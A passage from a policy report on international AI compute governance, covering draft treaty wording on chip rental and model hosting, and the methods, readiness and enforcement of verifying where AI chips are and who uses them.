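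The nuclear record is mixed. Britain and Canada helped with the American bomb project during the Second World War, but the United States then denied them access to the result. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, while Canada, which had much of the same knowledge, never built one. France tested a bomb in 1960 even though it was under NATO's protection, partly because it doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris.

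France's doubt applies to query access as well. An ally will rely on someone else's model only if it expects to still have access next year. It has less reason to expect that after the June 2026 shutdown, when the "trusted partners" who regained Mythos 5 first were American. Washington could promise not to cut an ally off without long notice, but the ability to do so quickly is one of the main reasons for hosting a model instead of sending the weights. Making access more dependable would therefore reduce the supplier's control.

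The argument is also much stronger for query access than for reserved computing. An ally with 3 million reserved chips has the means to train its own frontier model without having to build the data centers. Query access doesn't give it those means, apart from whatever it can distil from the model's answers.

### What draft agreements say

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft treaty on AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its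 use. Each country would register the clusters within its borders and update the list every 90 days.

The draft limits training runs, not how many chips each country has, so A's reservation for C would not exceed any quota. A training run above the limit would be illegal whether C did it at home, in A's data centers or through a company it owned elsewhere. Limiting the activity therefore avoids most of the problems with location and ownership. The draft deliberately doesn't limit how much C can use existing models, because it aims to preserve the benefits of current AI.

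The rules on transfer are less complete. Countries would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval, which would be presumed for sales to other members and presumed denied for sales to non-members. But the draft defines 20 terms, including "AI hardware" and "training run", but not "transfer". The same omission has kept lawyers arguing about nuclear sharing for decades. The EAR avoid part of the problem by treating a change of user as a transfer even if the item stays where it is.

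If C were not a member, A could not normally sell it 3 million chips but could apparently rent them to it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this in their notes but accept it because the chips would still be monitored. They add that members could also ban non-members from renting chips or querying models. However, their Article I says that only members may "own or operate" chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision, and a country that runs its own programs on rented chips is arguably operating them. States could therefore dispute whether renting is allowed, with one side citing the notes and the other citing the article.

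Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement has a similar gap. It would bar countries without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips, and Belfield expects this would also deny them the most powerful AI systems. That follows only if they can't rent chips or query models in a country that has them.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how a treaty between NATO's members and China to limit AI training should end. The treaty would leave out Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Gulf states, which include some of the most likely candidates for American hosting. Finke recommends letting a member withdraw on four months' notice, for example if an outsider obtained enough chips to catch up, because the outsider would first have to build a data center, which has taken at least about four months in the fastest case. An outsider that rented finished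 capacity could start much sooner. Members would then have to rely on the host to tell them, since they would see little construction to warn them.

### Wording that would catch hosting

A ban on all foreign use of chips would catch hosting, but it would also stop a Brazilian hospital from using an American cloud service. A workable clause has to exclude small customers and follow large ones wherever they go. It might read:

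> If a customer uses or reserves more than 9 million H100-hours in any twelve months, the largest number of chips it had at one time counts toward the limit of the State that controls the customer or in which its ultimate parent is based. This applies wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. Customers under common control count as one.

Nine million H100-hours is roughly what 1,000 H100s provide in a year. A hospital group in C that rented 200 of them all year would use about 1.75 million hours, so its chips would not count toward C's total. If C's defence ministry borrowed 3 million chips for a week, it would use 504 million hours and add all 3 million chips to the total. The clause measures hours, so it would also cover a ministry that bought an enormous number of queries instead of reserving chips, as long as the provider recorded how much computing those queries used.

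This clause should add to a count by location, not replace it, or A could refill its own data centers in the way described above. The clause would also require C's government to interfere in business. A carmaker in C that rented 5,000 chips abroad would use up part of the national allowance, so the government would have to decide which companies could rent on that scale. The exact threshold depends on how much of this interference the parties will accept.

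Weights need a clause of their own, because a licensed copy can run on very few chips:

> A State transfers a model if it lets another State, or a person or body there, hold the weights or run them on machines that the supplier does not control.

Under this wording, a licensed copy counts as a transfer even if the supplier keeps legal title. Query access does not, and neither does a model that an American company runs in its own data center in Abu Dhabi, unless the host can access the machines. The clause would also cover a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. The parties might not want that, so they should decide openly in advance whether to include it.

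If A's treaty partners accept that C may use 3 million chips, C could also let a non-member, D, run work on some of them through a company in C. A would see only its approved customer. The clause on computing power would count those chips against D only if someone knew that D was using them. A would therefore need the right to ask C whose work it was running, and to stop the service if C refused to answer.

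## Methods of checking who uses chips and models

To tell who benefits from a chip, an inspector needs to know where it is, who owns it, who pays to use it, what it runs and who gets the results. Each method of checking establishes only one or two of these facts. Location is the easiest to check, but it reveals little about rental or hosting, where someone far away uses the chip without moving it.

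### Registries and sales records

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record each change of owner or site, from manufacture to destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of hardware controls, compares this to nuclear material accounting. A registry alone can't confirm that the recorded owner still has the chip.

Sales records already show who owns most leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers accounts for only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could identify the owners of many of the chips not yet traced, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for.

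New chips would be easier to register than old ones, because few companies make them and only three make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Keeping the registry accurate would be harder. If a reseller falsely reports that 1,000 chips are still in its warehouse, the entry will look correct until someone inspects the warehouse or the chips transmit their location.

### Location checks by signal delay

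A chip can help prove its own location if it contains a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with its key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds:

- 10 ÷ 2 = 5 milliseconds each way
- 5 × 200 = 1,000 km at most

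Signals travel about 1.5 times as fast through air or space as through optical fibre, so the absolute limit is 1,500 km. If the landmark is in Singapore, even that limit rules out China, since the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is roughly 1,900 km away.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. Busy networks and indirect routes add delay, so a chip in Malaysia might take 30 milliseconds to answer the same server. That would show only that the chip is within 3,000 km of the server, an area that includes Malaysia and much of southern China. Inspectors would have a reason to look further, but no evidence that anyone had moved the chip. Using several landmark servers narrows the area because the chip must be within range of all of them, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

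The result also depends on the key staying secret, because if someone extracted it, another device could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call key extraction the main security problem with the method.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that researchers have built a rudimentary version of location verification for the H100, and suggests that manufacturers could add the function through a firmware update. Nvidia now offers Fleet Intelligence, software that data center operators install on their servers. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Nvidia could estimate which country a chip was in from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

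Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's monitoring software was of little use against smuggling while it was voluntary, because operators could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all neoclouds outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the software's coverage at more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counts.

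TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the Fleet Intelligence software can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not chips from the H100's generation. Nvidia has not said when the requirement for foreign neoclouds to use the software will take effect or how it will verify locations during an audit.

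Even a perfect location check would not flag the 2,304 chips that INF Tech rents in Jakarta, because they are in Indonesia even when engineers in Shanghai use them. The Megaspeed case has the same difficulty. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and counted every chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If the count was right, it is good evidence against the claim that Megaspeed shipped chips to China, but not against the claim that Megaspeed bought them for Chinese companies to use remotely.

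### Inspections and power use

Inspectors can show that chips were in a data center on a given day by reading their serial numbers. They should also confirm that the machines are real, because American prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that one smuggling network had used replica servers to deceive inspectors. Short-notice visits provide stronger evidence than scheduled ones because the operator has less time to prepare.

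Electricity use gives a rough check on a site's chip count between visits. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. If a data center has declared that many chips but draws only 2 megawatts, officials should ask where the rest are. There may be an innocent explanation, because operators sometimes wait months to install new chips.

Power consumption is a poor way to count chips exactly, however. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, but that neither necessarily draws its rated power. Processors, storage and cooling also use electricity, in amounts that vary from site to site. At a site with 10,000 H100s, an undercount of 5 per cent would miss 500 chips, enough to hold 25 copies of Kimi K3.

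Inspectors also have to find undeclared data centers. Satellites can detect large ones by their cooling equipment. In one study, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. A site with 758 H100s, enough to exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule, would therefore be very hard to see from space. Koopmanschap and Barten add that nobody can rule out the existence of even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its operator actively hides it.

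### Customer and ownership checks

Rental is easier to detect by checking customers than by checking chips. A data center can ask a customer for company records, the names of its owners and the source of its money. Since November 2026, BIS has expected chip suppliers to obtain such checks. Nvidia also requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers, according to The Straits Times.

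If the documents are genuine, these checks establish who signed the contract. The real user may be someone else, as with the Chinese developer that rented through a company in Kuala Lumpur. A provider can spot some front companies by comparing a customer's size with its orders, since a new firm with three directors has to explain why it needs 2,400 chips. But a provider that earns most of its revenue from one tenant has little reason to press that tenant for an explanation.

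Employees often know things that are missing from the documents. For example, a data center engineer may know which company's staff log in, and an accountant may know who pays. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would give people who report illegal exports 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For a penalty as large as Applied Materials' $252 million, the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million.

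### Classifying and recording what chips run

Inspectors can also try to work out what kind of job a chip is doing from its power use and network traffic. When thousands of chips train a model together, they exchange far more data than when they answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify jobs by power use alone if a government were trying to disguise them. Classification might work if inspectors could see the code for a while and learn what each kind of job looks like.

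They are more hopeful about physically limiting the connections between chips. For example, a data center could connect 128 chips with fast links but allow only a slow connection to anything outside the group. The chips could still run models that answer questions in text, but could not be used efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the wiring but would not need to see any code.

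Classification is too coarse to check claims under BIS's exemption for recommender systems, because training a recommender and training a chatbot would both count as training. Checking these claims would require a record of the programs themselves.

The chips or devices attached to them could keep such a record. The operator would declare what it ran, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the work in a data center that both sides trusted to see whether the results matched. They would then work out how much computing time remained unexplained. Suppose a data center runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and inspectors confirm 700,000 of them. At 40 per cent of top speed, the other 20,000 could supply:

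- 396 trillion operations per second × 3,600 seconds = 1.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour
- 20,000 × 1.43 × 10¹⁸ = 2.9 × 10²² operations

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The chips could have done about 3 per cent of that in the unexplained hours, so the inspectors could conclude that those hours were not enough on their own for a banned run. But 36 sites with the same number of unexplained hours would together have enough for one.

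Such records can describe the program very precisely without showing who benefits from it, because the record of a training run looks the same whether the developer keeps the model or later sells it.

### Limits on data leaving a site

A data center that holds valuable weights can restrict how much data leaves it. Answers in text are tiny compared with a model, so a limit that would make it very slow to copy the weights over the network can still leave room for many users. With a limit of 2 gigabytes a day, and answers of about 3 kilobytes (roughly 500 words):

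- Kimi K3's weights: 1,560 gigabytes ÷ 2 = 780 days
- Answers: 2 gigabytes ÷ 3 kilobytes = about 670,000 a day

Even with the limit, someone could still carry the weights out on a drive or distill the model from its answers. The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba average 640,000 a day over 45 days, so at 3 kilobytes each, all the answers would have fitted within the limit. The limit would also be awkward for data centers that rent out chips, since customers normally expect to download the models they train. A host could impose it on an ally that has agreed only to send queries, but would struggle to impose it on one that has paid for reserved chips to train its own model.

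### Which methods cover which routes

| Method | Purchase by a subsidiary | Rental | Copied weights | Distillation | Hosting for an ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and sales records | Useful if they include parent companies | Show the chips' owner, not the tenant | No help | No help | Count chips by owner and declared site, not by user |
| Signal delay | Shows whether chips have stayed in the region, not who owns them | No help | No help | No help | Confirms the location only |
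| Inspections and power use | Can reveal missing chips | Little help without customer records | No help | No help | Confirm the number of chips |
| Customer and ownership checks | Main check | Main check, but weak against fronts | Help only with authorised holders | Help, but weak against resellers | Show who has the contract |
| Workload classification | No help | Could reveal a large training run | Little help | Little help, since requests look ordinary | Could separate training from answering queries |
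| Records of what ran | No help | Show the program, but need a customer's name beside it | Could identify a model on monitored machines | Request logs can reveal coordinated accounts | Could measure how much the ally used |
| Limits on data leaving | No help | Could keep a trained model on site | Main safeguard before a theft | No help | Help keep the weights with the supplier |

Copied weights and distillation are the hardest to check, because none of these methods will find the weights or answers once they are on machines that nobody monitors. For rental, it could work well to combine customer checks, which identify the tenant, with records of how much computing time the tenant used. Location checks mainly help by making it harder to move chips from a monitored site to an unmonitored one.

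### How ready the methods are

Simple location checks are close to ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the software version as feasible in the near term. It cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. A version built into the hardware, with strong protection against tampering, still needs research. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart gave location checks a "high" rating but expected them to take two to four years. Nvidia had a basic version about a year later, but it would not satisfy a government worried about tampering by another government.

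Scher and Thiergart expected most other methods to need years of research. One exception was a secure processor that could be added to existing chips, which they thought engineers could probably design and test in less than two years. Inspectors could start visiting data centers immediately if governments let them in.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper concludes that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until research advances substantially. Methods that rely on people could start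 sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that existing proposals, combined with the option of shutting a site down, would be enough to control chips that inspectors already know about and to track new ones. They are less confident about finding hidden chips, which they think will become unworkable first as developers need less computing power to train a dangerous model.

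Most of these estimates concern treaties, where the potential cheater is a government. Export controls mainly deal with companies, many of which need Nvidia to fill their next order. A software check that a foreign intelligence service could defeat may still catch an ordinary reseller, so the United States has less reason to wait for perfect hardware than the surveys might suggest.

### Who does the checking

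BIS carries out checks abroad with very few people. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, and that officers stationed abroad did about 88 per cent of them. These checks covered all kinds of controlled goods. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, said in *FY27 BIS Budget* in July that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas, which would mean about 65 checks each per year. New Kerala (2026) quotes a congresswoman, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, as saying that only 11 officers were doing such checks, which would mean nearly 150 each.

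An audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2026) found that officers check less than 1 per cent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. Checking so few is tolerable if officers pick the riskiest shipments, but that requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to know which shipments those are.

Kessler asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million for fiscal 2027, which would increase positions from 299 to 669 and officials overseas to 65. BIS also wants larger fines. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the deal or about $374,000, whichever is higher. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), BIS's head of enforcement, told Congress that this was not enough to deter violators.

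American officials can visit foreign data centers only if the host country cooperates, and hosts have mixed incentives. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Malaysia therefore has reason to keep Chinese tenants, but also to satisfy Washington, which can cut off its supply of chips.

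Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips that leave the country, but it requires no licence to bring them in. Officials haven't counted the chips on arrival, so they can't tell how many have gone missing. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, set out plans to make data centers disclose how many AI chips they import, how much electricity they use, where they are, who operates them and who their largest customers are. The Straits Times reports that the duty would cover only chips subject to American export controls.

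Operators would also have to pay for all the electricity they reserve, even if they use only half. This is mainly meant to stop them from reserving power they don't need, but it would also make it more expensive to keep an empty site as cover for chips that have gone elsewhere. Johari has not said whether operators must report the chips' serial numbers or whether officials will visit the sites. Without serial numbers, an inspector could find the right number of chips but not know whether they were the same ones.

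It is also unclear what Malaysia could do with the information. On 12 November Johari said he did not see what law would let him investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary if it had bought the chips for its own use in data centers, according to bdnews24's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Twelve days later he said agencies were checking the company. Host countries also need information from the US government. Singapore's authorities said they had received only "limited information or assistance" from American officials during a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed.

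### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). As of 4 December it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the last committee chairman who needed to approve it had just done so. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

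The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted a chip. The department could choose location checks based on signal delay, or only periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text does not require surprise visits. ZDNet Korea adds that the act does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the department could accept their existing security practices. The act could therefore produce a serious tracking system or little more than paperwork, depending on what the department chooses.

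The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

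The act is aimed at smuggling, so it would not reveal who rents a chip that has stayed where it should be. Another bill in the same package, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.

### Privacy, sovereignty and hidden access

Customers may not want a manufacturer or a foreign government to know exactly where their chips are. Signal delay usually shows no more than the country, unless the landmark is close by. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that could reveal even less, by measuring its own position and confirming only that it is in a permitted area. Records of what chips ran are much more sensitive, because they could expose a company's models and data. Inspectors would need ways to check these records without reading their contents, and those methods still need research.

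Governments may also object to American officials, or a company acting for them, auditing data centers on their territory. The host country's officials could instead run the landmark servers and visit the sites, sharing only the results. The United States would have to trust a government that profits from the data centers, but could ask to join some of the visits.

China worries that tracking functions could hide more harmful ones. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. Days later Nvidia said that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

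That is a good argument against a secret off switch, but a weaker one against location checks, which only require the chip to sign a message. Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip, and customers can examine its code. Still, a Chinese buyer can't easily inspect everything inside the chip, so open code won't remove the suspicion. Inspectors also have less reason to trust reports from software that the customer installs and manages.

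Baker and colleagues suggest using separate monitoring devices that both sides have examined, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through the hardware. These safeguards suit a treaty that China has joined, but they are much harder to arrange for export controls that Washington imposes alone, because China has no part in designing the checks and little reason to believe American assurances about them.
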